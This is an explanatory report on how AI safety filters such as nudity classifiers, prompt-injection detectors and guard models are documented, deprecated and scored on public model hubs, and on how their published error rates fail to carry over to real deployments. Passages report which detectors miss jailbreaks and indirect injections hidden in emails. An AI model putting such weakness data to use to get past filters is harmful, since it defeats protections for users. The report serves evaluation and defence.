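# Labeling and withdrawing unreliable AI safety tools on public model hubs

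## How safety tools are published and reused

Many of the filters that websites and AI products use to catch unwanted images and text are models that someone else built and posted for anyone to download. One is Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, which sorts pictures into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work). In June 2026, its page on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, showed 6,164,908 downloads for the previous month. Falconsai did not list any kinds of pictures that the model gets wrong in the page's "Limitations" section.

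A safety tool is a released model meant to flag harmful, unwanted or machine-made content. It comes with a description, a test score, a download count and sometimes a warning, a link to a newer version or a withdrawal notice. This information may not keep people from relying on a tool where it fails, because a developer can use a model such as Falconsai's without ever opening its page.

### What the tools take in and return

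Most safety tools are classifiers. A classifier scores a piece of content on each of a fixed set of labels, usually with a number between 0 and 1. *Guardrails*, a catalogue from Mozilla.ai, which makes open-source software for AI developers, lists a classifier that scores a text on 12 categories of harm at once. A detector is a classifier that looks for a single property, such as nudity, machine-written text or a prompt injection (text that tries to make a language model follow instructions other than those of its developer or user). Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* demonstrates a detector for malicious prompts on the text "Hello, world!", which scores 0.001 and so counts as benign.

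A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, checks whether a prompt to a language model or a response from one breaks a safety policy. According to Mozilla.ai's reference page *Llama Guard*, software inserts the user's prompt, and optionally the response, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories. The model then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. Mozilla.ai's software returns no score with this verdict, so developers who use it have no threshold to adjust.

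If a tool gives a score, someone has to turn it into a decision, usually by setting a threshold at or above which the software treats the content as harmful. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Falconsai's sample code has no explicit threshold. It picks the label with the higher score, which with two labels is equivalent to a threshold of one half.

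Some rules are more elaborate. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard that scores a chatbot's response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the chatbot is still producing it. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the score at token *t*, the guard declares the response unsafe at the first token where

*p<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 0.975, or both *p<sub>t−1</sub>* ≥ 0.70 and *p<sub>t</sub>* ≥ 0.70.

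The rule flags a response after one very high score or two fairly high scores in a row. It is meant to catch harmful answers of only two or three tokens, which a rule that waits for a long run of high scores would miss. Most test sets contain so few short answers that missing them barely changes the average score. The guard only supplies a signal, and the application around it decides whether to cut the response off, replace the rest of it or send it to a human reviewer.

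### From a page on a hub to a running filter

A model hub is a public site where people store, describe and download model files. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a recorded history. In May 2024, the repository for Falconsai's classifier held a 343-megabyte file of weights (the numbers that training produced), a 724-byte configuration file that supplies software with the label names, among other things, and a text file of about 5 kilobytes called README.md. Its history contained 15 commits, or saved sets of changes. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* calls a commit a "revision" of the project.

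The README file is the model card, and the hub displays it as the body of the model's page. It contains free text for readers and a block of machine-readable fields, called metadata, for things like the license, the language and the model from which this one derives. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a card "should describe" the model's intended uses and limitations, its training data and its evaluation results. But one engineer interviewed for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) pointed out that authors can upload any model they like, because Hugging Face does not enforce any form of documentation. The software needs the weights and the configuration file to run the model, but it does not need the card.

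A developer who does visit the page finds sample code to copy. The essential part is one line:

`pipeline("image-classification", model="Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection")`

Running it makes Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, fetch the files and hand back a working classifier. A second line gives the classifier a picture. At no point does the card appear on the developer's screen. (The fetching does add to the download counter, which, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, counts requests for certain files and not people.)

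Many developers use a wrapper library, which is software that loads a hub model for them. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents one from Mozilla.ai that handles the input and output of each supported model. The developer names a tool, passes it a text and reads a field called `valid`, which is either true or false. This is convenient but hides a lot. For Llama Guard, for example, the library sets `valid` to false if the generated text contains the word "unsafe" and to true in every other case, so a garbled answer would count as a pass.

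Warnings can be lost when a tool is reused. Protect AI, a security company, publishes a detector for prompt injections. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists three limits. The detector does not handle prompts in languages other than English, does not detect jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules), and raises false alarms on system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The company also makes LLM Guard, a wrapper library that loads this detector. The library's documentation, Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, repeats the advice about system prompts but leaves out the other two limits.

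Models are also republished on other sites. Replicate, a service that runs models on its own machines, hosts Falconsai's classifier with a copy of its model card and had logged 154.8 million runs by September 2026. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists the same model as *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*. If Falconsai added a warning to the original card, Replicate's customers would see it only after somebody updated the copy.

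### Who handles the tool

Five parties are involved in publishing and using a safety tool. The author trains the tool and writes its model card. The hub stores the files and designs the tool's page, including which fields it has. The maker of a wrapper library chooses which tools to support and often suggests a threshold; Protect AI's sample code for its scanner sets it at 0.5. The deployer puts the tool into a product. The fifth party is the person whose text or image the tool checks, who may see only a refused upload and usually won't know that a model from a hub was behind it.

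Deployers range from companies to hobbyists. Administrators of forums that run on the Discourse software can switch on a module that scores every new image in posts and chat messages, and can set it to flag images automatically when they score above a threshold. In one post on a forum for Drupal, a system for building websites, a site owner asked for help with an error message and reported using the Falconsai model "to make sure that you can't upload bad images" (romulasry, 2026). That is a lot to expect of any classifier, and the Falconsai card does not describe which bad images the model is likely to miss.

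The best recent figures on authors and deployers come from a survey about language models in general, not safety tools. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, found 169,314 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that import models from Hugging Face, then questioned 50 people who publish models there and 95 who build on them. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models, and publishers named lack of time as the main obstacle. The most common worry among reusers was that models would not perform as claimed, which 42.1% put among their top three concerns. These percentages are rough, because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited reusers took part.

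The same respondents said that when documentation is missing, they look for details elsewhere, run small tests of their own, or switch to another model. This is reasonable for most software but works less well for filters, because what a filter misses is easy to overlook. A developer trying out a poor translation model will soon see poor translations, but testing a poor nudity classifier on a few dozen pictures may not reveal any problem. Later, the developer will hear about wrongly blocked pictures sooner than about the ones that got through, because users complain when their pictures are blocked.

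### Counting errors

Three measures describe how often a safety tool errs, all calculated from the same four counts. In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 1,000 messages, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Tool flags | Tool lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

A tool tested on 100 harmful and 900 harmless items might flag 80 of the harmful items and 45 of the harmless ones. Recall, also known as the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the tool flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 out of 125, or 64%).

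Authors often publish summary figures instead. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% in this example, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product, divided by their sum) and is about 0.71 here. It doesn't show whether the tool misses harm or raises too many false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If the same tool, with the same recall and false-positive rate, screens 10,000 messages of which only 100 are harmful, it still catches 80 of them but also flags 495 harmless messages. Its precision falls from 64% to about 14%. Harmful messages are rarer on most ordinary websites than in most test sets, so a deployer who reads only the published precision, without the proportion of harmful items in the test, learns very little about how many false alarms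 to expect.

### Three senses of "unreliable"

A safety tool can fail at the task it was built for. Lenin and colleagues give examples from guards for chatbot responses, which flag "coke" when it means the drink or "kill the lights" when it means turning them off. They also report a failure that was much harder to spot. To test whether a guard's verdict depends on the response, they paired a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. An early version of their own guard handled only 13.9% of these pairs correctly. Almost every harmful response in its training data was harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training by using the prompt alone. Further training on examples targeting this fault raised its average F1 score on six public tests from 72.8 to 83.6 (out of 100).

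A sound tool can also be used for a task it wasn't built for. Examples would be running Protect AI's detector on system prompts or German text, or using a guard for prompts to judge whether a whole exchange did any harm. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) draws on 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven language models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labeled malicious were safe, and most of these came from innocent exchanges that a prompt filter would have blocked. The researchers also tested existing guards, made for prompts or for other definitions of harm, against their own labels. Precision never exceeded 0.50, meaning at least half of the alarms were false. This is strong evidence against using the guards for this purpose, but little evidence against using them as their makers intended. A milder form of the problem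 is distribution shift, where the data a tool is used on differs from the data on which its author built and tested it.

The remaining sense concerns policy. Every safety tool reflects a view of what counts as harmful, and the deployer may hold a different one. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* gives this mismatch, along with unfamiliar text, as a reason why guards disappoint companies in practice. The policy is also hard to inspect. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier is not given a written policy. Its developers label thousands of examples according to one, and the classifier infers the boundary from the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) states that "a guard model is only as useful as the policy boundary it learns." For example, a guard that blocks a nurse's question about overdose thresholds on a medical site may be applying its training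 policy correctly.

OpenAI dealt with the mismatch by releasing models that take the deployer's own written policy as input alongside the content. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform these models, and that the models need a lot of time and computing power.

A card or warning would need different information for each of these problems. For errors on the tool's own task, it would need measured error rates for each kind of content. For misuse, it would need a plain statement of scope, which an author can write without running any tests. For a policy mismatch, it would need the policy itself, or at least the labeling rules, so that deployers can compare them with their own.

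### Deprecating, withdrawing and retracting

An author who no longer stands behind a tool can deprecate, withdraw, or retract it. Deprecating a tool means marking it as no longer recommended while leaving it available. Withdrawing it means ceasing to offer it, by closing a service or removing files. Retracting it means stating publicly that people should not rely on the tool or its reported results, whether or not the files remain. If an author withdraws a tool without explanation, deployers who already have a copy will have no reason to stop using it.

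LLM Guard has been discontinued, but its package still installs with the same command as before. Ben writes in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post for a company that sells a competing product, that the project's code repository was closed on July 9, 2026. Cankurt reports in *LLM Guard* that Protect AI has posted a notice that it no longer develops or maintains the project or its models on Hugging Face. Cankurt lists the project as deprecated and advises new users to choose something else. Protect AI doesn't claim in the notice that the detectors have become less accurate, but attackers will keep changing their methods while the detectors stay the same. In March 2026, Protect AI's collection page, *LLM Security*, showed about 293,000 downloads for the company's main prompt-injection detector.

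## What model cards say about failure

A deployer who wants to know where a filter fails will usually look first at its model card, which researchers designed for this purpose. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a one- or two-page record with it. They were reacting to failures discovered only once products were in use, such as commercial face-recognition software that did not detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT.

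"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under intended use, the card's author should list uses that are out of scope, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One suggested wording is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens." Under metrics, the author should give the rates of both missed cases and false alarms, along with the decision threshold, because a product's purpose determines which error matters more. The quantitative analyses should break down the results by "factors", such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting conditions.

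One of the two worked examples was Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, a safety tool built for Perspective API, which scores online comments. According to its card, the classifier is "not intended for fully automated moderation." The card also compares two versions of the classifier on template sentences that testers filled with words for different groups. The first version did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual". From this, a forum moderator could learn whose comments the tool was likely to misjudge. Mitchell and colleagues added that the templates covered only a small set of very specific comments.

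"Model Cards for Model Reporting" concedes that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. The paper considers it unlikely that cards will soon be standardized strictly enough to prevent misleading reports of results, so it also recommends outside audits.

### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face does not require a model card or any particular content in one. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, it advises authors to "document known limitations, biases, and ethical considerations", and the rest of its guidance on cards is also advisory. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) noted that the site does not check a card's content or structure when an author publishes a model. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found no card for about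 60% of the 55,280 models on the site in July 2022.

Hugging Face describes machine-readable model card fields for test results and even carbon emissions, but none for known failures. A developer can search the site for detectors by license but not by known weakness.

Model card authors can import a template full of placeholders. Hugging Face also built a card-writing tool, partly in response to a survey described in its *User Studies*. Eight people ranked the sections of a card, and the consensus was that uses, limitations and risks were the hardest to write. The tool therefore offers ready-made text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on wording common in the cards of much-downloaded models of the same type. This probably produces more cards with a limitations section, but text chosen by model type can't describe what a particular model got wrong.

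### Five cards compared

The cards of real safety tools vary a great deal. Falconsai's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification* is the card of the image filter with six million monthly downloads. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* covers ShieldGemma 2, which checks images against a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) is a technical report on guard models that apply a deployer's own policy to text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a short web page about a detector of malicious prompts, which comes in two sizes (86M and 22M). It refers readers to a full card on GitHub, which hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* reproduces on Hugging Face. The fifth tool is a small community model, which Hritvik7654's *guard* presents as a fine-tuned version of the text model ModernBERT.

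| Card | Purpose | Harm missed | Harmless content flagged | Test data | Uses advised against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | Filtering explicit or inappropriate images | Not given | Not given | Unpublished; about 16,000 images, by calculation | None by name; results "may vary" on other tasks |
| Google, ShieldGemma 2 | Screening images for sexual, dangerous and violent content | 8–10% of harmful test images | Not given; 8–10%, by calculation | About 500 synthetic images per policy | Only those that Google's general terms prohibit |
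| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Labeling text under the deployer's policy | No rate | No rate | One internal set, two public sets | Chatting with end users |
| hipocap, copy of Meta's card | Flagging explicit attempts to override instructions | 2.5% (86M) or 11.3% (22M) of English attacks | 1%, fixed for the test | Private benchmark | None; inputs over 512 tokens need splitting |
| Hritvik7654 | Not given | About 5% | 1%, fixed for the test | Not given | Not given |

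Falconsai's model card reports an accuracy of 98.04% but not the number of test images. Multiplying the test's running time (304.98 seconds) by its speed (52.462 images per second), both listed on the card, gives 16,000 images, of which the model got 314 wrong. Since 16,000 is a fifth of the roughly 80,000 images in Falconsai's private collection, the test images probably came from the same collection as the training images. If so, the score is weak evidence of how accurately the model classifies images from other sources.

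Falconsai doesn't divide the 314 errors into missed images and false alarms, or reveal how many of the test images were explicit. If half of them were explicit and every error was a miss, recall would be 96%. If only a tenth were explicit, the same 314 misses would bring recall down to 80%, though accuracy would still be 98.04%. The card defines "nsfw" only as "explicit or inappropriate content", so a deployer can't know how Falconsai labeled swimwear, paintings or medical photographs. In a closing disclaimer, Falconsai encourages users to assess whether the model suits their own data, which is sound advice but leaves users to find all the failures themselves.

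The card for Hritvik7654's model has impressive scores but almost no explanation. Its tag, "Generated from Trainer", indicates that training software drafted the text, including the detection rate of 94.75% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Under the headings for the description, the uses and limitations, and the data, the author left only the placeholder "More information needed". A reader can't tell whether the model detects insults, jailbreaks or something else. The model is unlikely to be doing much damage, since it had only 25 downloads in a month.

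Meta's full card is the most useful of the five on error rates, and it shows why the choice of measure matters. In English, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, rose only from 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard to 0.998 for the larger second-generation model. Recall, the share of attacks detected, rose from 21.2% to 97.5% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The old detector missed almost four-fifths of the attacks at that setting, but a reader who saw only the AUC would have thought it nearly as good as the new one.

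Even so, a developer can't simply rely on the 97.5% recall figure. Meta doesn't give the threshold that produces a false-positive rate of 1%, and its sample code picks the label with the higher score. The recall figures also cover only English. For other languages, Meta reports only an AUC, which is 0.942 for the smaller model.

Meta states that the detector flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful, so it can't replace a filter for dangerous requests. Meta also lists more general limitations: attackers may develop new methods against the detector, results depend on the application, and the smaller model is weaker in languages other than English. Developers who read only Meta's short web page will find the 512-token limit and the advice to train the model further on their own data, but not this list.

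Google publishes precision and recall for each of ShieldGemma 2's three policies, as well as the share of test images that broke the policy. It doesn't publish false-positive rates, but a reader can work them out. If *h* is the share of harmful images in the test,

false-positive rate = recall × *h* / (1 − *h*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

For violent images, recall is 90.4%, precision is 80.3% and *h* is 32%, which gives a false-positive rate of about 10%. If the error rates stayed the same on a site where 1% of pictures are violent, only about 8% of the pictures flagged as violent would actually be violent. Few readers are likely to do this calculation, so a deployer could mistakenly expect the published 80%.

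Google's limitations section is less informative than its numbers. Google warns there that the training and test data might not represent real-world conditions and that the model is highly sensitive to the wording of the policy. The second warning is valuable, since deployers may well rewrite the policies. But almost the same paragraph appears in *shieldgemma-2b / README.md*, Google's card for an earlier model that checks text. Neither warning is specific to images, and Google doesn't describe any kind of picture that the newer model gets wrong.

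Readers can sometimes get a card improved. In *Policy rules definition*, posted on the earlier model's page, AmenRa pointed out that Google had published the wording of only its hate speech policy, and asked for the others. Google then added them to the cards for all three sizes of the model.

OpenAI's report is the longest of the five documents, but most of it, including eight of its ten tables, covers gpt-oss-safeguard's performance as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI says it wanted to check that this use would be safe because anyone can use an open model this way. The language test, which covers 14 languages, was also run only in a chat setting, and OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't directly measure how well the models classify content in those languages.

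OpenAI's main internal result for classification is a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. These low figures are hard to interpret because the model received several policies at once and got credit for a text only if it was right about all of them. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score about 48%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so a deployer can't convert the result into an error rate for a single policy. For the two public test sets, OpenAI reports only F1 scores, of roughly 79% to 83%.

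OpenAI's limitations section covers only the models' running costs and their accuracy compared with dedicated classifiers. Several pages later, OpenAI says that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. Anyone who plans to show this reasoning to a moderator as an explanation needs to know that, but could easily miss it by reading only the limitations section.

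None of the five documents breaks down false alarms by group of people or by kind of harmless content. Mitchell and colleagues gave false-positive rates by age and gender in their other worked example, a classifier that detects smiling faces. A useful list of failures can be short. Bhat and colleagues praise Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in camera pictures. Nvidia warns that the model may not work as expected on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, or in dark lighting. An installer can check a camera against those conditions in a few minutes.

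### How common the gaps are

Surveys of model cards suggest that these omissions are normal, but they cover models of all kinds, so they only indicate what to expect of safety tools. The best-known survey, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), used keywords to find the sections of 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. It found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

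Even a card with a limitations section may not describe the model's weaknesses. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found that only 27.2% of the sections discussed the model's own limitations. Multiplying this by the share of cards with a limitations section suggests that about one card in twenty had such a discussion. Disclaimers, such as a statement that a model is not intended for production, may protect the author but don't help a deployer predict errors. They appeared in 89.2% of the limitations sections among the top 100 models.

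Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 378 model cards. Only one card (0.3%) included "Caveats and recommendations", the last section in the original model card proposal. They also classed 31% of the intended-use sections as empty, so counting headings overstates how much information cards contain.

More recent figures are not clearly better. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found documented technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Adding up their figures by task gives documented limitations for about 36% of text classifiers and 20% of image classifiers, the categories that include many safety tools. These numbers are rough and probably too low. The tool found no statement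 of intended use for any model, although Lang Oreamuno and colleagues had found a section with that purpose in about half of their sample.

Automatic tools struggle partly because card authors use different headings. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documentation they studied, which included 100 Hugging Face cards. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses. Card authors often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

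Bhat and colleagues had found statements about when not to use a model in only 32% of 132 documents from Hugging Face, GitHub and companies. The rise to 60% may be real progress, or it may have occurred because the two groups chose their documents differently.

It is also unclear whether popular tools have cards that are more candid about failure. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. None of the 31 features it measured records whether a card mentions a failure. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in card content between the 100 most downloaded models and the next 270, but all 370 models were popular.

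### What happens when cards get fuller

Liang and colleagues tested whether a better card changes how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write and had about 600 words on average. They uploaded the cards in two batches in November 2022 and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They made the same comparison for 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged. To estimate the effect, they subtracted the percentage change for these models from the change for the models with new cards, which removes any rise or fall that affected both groups.

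The results differed between the two batches. In the first, with 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and by 2.4% without, which showed no sign of an effect. In the second, with 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) and did not change significantly in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That is possible, but with so few models, the safer conclusion is that a fuller card may raise downloads by an unknown amount.

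Downloads are also the wrong outcome to measure for safety tools. If people learn from a card that a filter fails on drawings, those who need to filter drawings should download it less. The experiment did not measure whether readers chose more suitable models, changed a threshold or ran their own tests.

Bhat and colleagues built DocML to help people write model cards. It is an add-on for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. DocML lists the card's sections next to the code, with a short description of each, and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card. In a study, sixteen people worked on a flawed draft card, eight of them with DocML. Three of those eight wrote something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input. None of the other eight did, although the researchers had told everyone about model cards beforehand.

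The prompts did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had left three contradictions between the draft card and the code for each participant to find. Participants with the add-on fixed 9 out of 24, and those without it fixed 10. This was a short laboratory study with very few people, but the result is plausible because a reminder can get an author to address a topic but can't supply facts the author hasn't checked.

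### Why authors leave failures out

Authors have a weak excuse for not writing a card if a decent one takes 40 minutes, but testing the model costs money. To report how often a nudity filter flags medical photographs, an author needs correctly labeled medical photographs and time to examine the errors. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, and that companies in a hurry to release a product treat it as secondary. A hobbyist who posts a classifier for free has even less reason to pay for such work.

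Often the test data doesn't exist. Google says its data might not be representative because benchmarks for content moderation are scarce. Mitchell and colleagues foresaw this and suggested artificial examples, which both Google and the makers of the toxicity card used. Artificial examples can reveal a failure that the testers thought of, such as a bias against the word "gay", but are less likely to reveal one that nobody expected.

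Authors also gain little from reporting failures. One respondent to a survey by Hugging Face wrote of model cards, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model." That gives authors a reason to write a card, but not to report failures in it. An author who reports a false-positive rate of 10% may lose users to a rival who reports an accuracy of 98%, even if the rival's filter is worse. Liang and colleagues note that model cards, unlike scientific papers, don't go through peer review. Mamirov and colleagues add that users and regulators lack practical ways to check whether a card is complete, so leaving something out rarely has consequences.

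Some authors may also fear helping attackers, since a list of the harmful inputs that a filter misses would show how to get past it. None of the five documents gives this as a reason for leaving anything out, so its influence is unknown. It is a good reason to withhold the inputs themselves, but a weaker reason to withhold error rates by category, which OpenAI publishes for its chatbot tests without printing the hostile prompts. Anyone can download an open model and test it in private, so omitting failures hides less from a determined attacker than from an ordinary deployer. Fear of helping attackers also hardly explains why the cards contain so little about false alarms, because knowing which harmless pictures a filter blocks is little help in getting a harmful one through.

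## How far published scores hold elsewhere

Even honest, complete test results can mislead deployers about how well a safety tool will work for them. A score describes the tool's performance at one threshold, on one set of test items labeled under one policy. Deployers usually change at least one of these, often without noticing.

### One detector, two sets of scores

Protect AI published two sets of results for its prompt-injection detector. Accuracy was 99.93% on the company's own evaluation set. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, accuracy fell to 95.25%, with 91.59% precision and 99.74% recall. The second set of results is much more useful for judging how well the detector works elsewhere.

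A drop of less than five points in accuracy may look harmless, but nearly all of it consists of false alarms. Protect AI doesn't give a false-positive rate, so a reader has to derive it. Let *a* be the accuracy, *p* the precision, *r* the recall and *h* the share of attacks among the test prompts. Missed attacks make up (1 − *r*) × *h* of all prompts, and false alarms make up *r* × *h* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. Together they equal the error rate:

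1 − *a* = *h* × [(1 − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *p*) / *p*].

With Protect AI's figures, this becomes 0.0475 = *h* × 0.0942, so *h* is about 0.504. The test therefore contained roughly 10,090 attacks and 9,910 harmless prompts. The detector missed about 26 attacks and flagged about 920 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of about 9.3%. The same calculation for the company's own evaluation set gives a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. On unfamiliar prompts, the detector caught almost the same share of attacks but was roughly a hundred times as likely to flag a harmless prompt.

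Half of the prompts in this test were attacks. Suppose instead that 1% of an application's 10,000 prompts are attacks, and that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

| | Protect AI's second test | Hypothetical application |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of attacks | About 50% | 1% |
| Attacks caught | About 10,060 | About 100 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | About 920 | About 920 |
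| Precision | 92% | About 10% |

The detector works just as well in the application as in the test, yet nine out of ten of its alarms are now false. If *f* is the false-positive rate, the general rule is

precision = *r* × *h* / [*r* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)].

With one attack in a thousand prompts, precision would be about 1%. A few hundred false alarms would do little damage if the application only logs them, but an application that blocks every flagged prompt would refuse about one innocent prompt in eleven.

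Protect AI also gives results for the detector's first version on the same prompts. They imply a false-positive rate of about 10%, so the upgrade did little to reduce false positives.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Authors often draw their test items from the same collections as their training items. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this can inflate a score. Fomin gathered 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it processed them. In the usual test, prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test portions. For a stricter test, Fomin trained a classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

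With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. It also varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. A developer can't tell in advance which of these datasets a new application will resemble.

Fomin thinks the classifiers probably learned, in part, to recognize the datasets. Several datasets contain only attacks, and several contain none. All the Enron emails, for example, count as harmless, so a classifier can do well by learning what an Enron email looks like. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. This doesn't prove the explanation, and removing the shortcuts Fomin had identified barely changed the results. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the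 gap.

These were research classifiers, but Fomin also ran some published detectors on the same prompts. Protect AI's detector flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts, fewer than its model card implies. It caught 73.6% of jailbreaks, although Protect AI says it doesn't detect them. But it caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, a document or another program's output. An AI agent that reads a user's inbox needs protection against these attacks, and Protect AI doesn't list this weakness among the detector's limits.

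Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and was comparing these detectors with Fomin's own method. The test also converted whole conversations into plain text, a format that may not suit Protect AI's detector. Even so, the gap between 8% and 99.74% is too large for a deployer to ignore.

A rival detector from the company Deepset caught more than 99% of the indirect injections but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. A model card that gave only its recall would make a nearly useless filter look very good. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English attacks in Meta's own test. In Fomin's test, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections. It also raised fewer false alarms in Fomin's test (0.4% against 1% in Meta's), so a stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. Meta had also warned that the model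 flags only explicit attempts to override instructions.

Image filters have the same weakness. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), a benchmark by Qu, Shen and colleagues, classifiers trained only on real-world pictures did worse on AI-generated ones, which differ in style and subject matter. Anyone who installs such a filter on a site full of generated images is relying on a score measured on a different kind of picture.

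### Other thresholds, other policies

A published score can also stop applying when a deployer changes a setting. When Fomin raised one classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but its recall on jailbreaks also fell, from 71.2% to 59.5%. Either threshold is acceptable, but it is misleading to report the recall from one with the false-positive rate from the other.

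General-purpose language models used as filters often have no threshold, but changing the wording of their instructions has an effect similar to changing a threshold. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B with four wordings of the same task. With one wording, it detected 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it detected 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. With the strictest wording, it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Google warns that ShieldGemma is similarly sensitive to wording.

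Differences in policy are harder to spot, because each side may regard its own labels as obvious. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, tested three public nudity classifiers on works of art. They used 143 contemporary works that social media companies had censored, provided by an activist group, along with 3,173 older and newer nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted all the art as safe.

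The three classifiers flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the censored works, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes. NudeNet, whose makers report 94.7% accuracy on their own data, flagged about a third of the censored works. The dating app Bumble's classifier flagged the least art because it was more permissive about nudity overall, and it caught only 72% of the pornography. All three agreed on only 60 of the 143 censored works.

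A museum would find these results terrible, but a children's games site might be happy with them, since it probably doesn't want nudes of any kind. Published accuracy doesn't show which of them should use the filter, because it depends on how the author labeled such pictures.

Policy is only part of the explanation, though. Two of the three classifiers flagged female nudes in the WikiArt collection significantly more often than male ones (8.3% against 5.5% for NudeNet), which few deployers would choose as a policy.

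### Two benchmarks of guard models

Outside benchmarks should help, because they put many tools through the same test. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) set out to build one free of influence from companies that sell filters. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them dedicated filters and others general-purpose language models instructed to act as filters. They evaluated different tasks separately, so a system could score well on one and badly on another.

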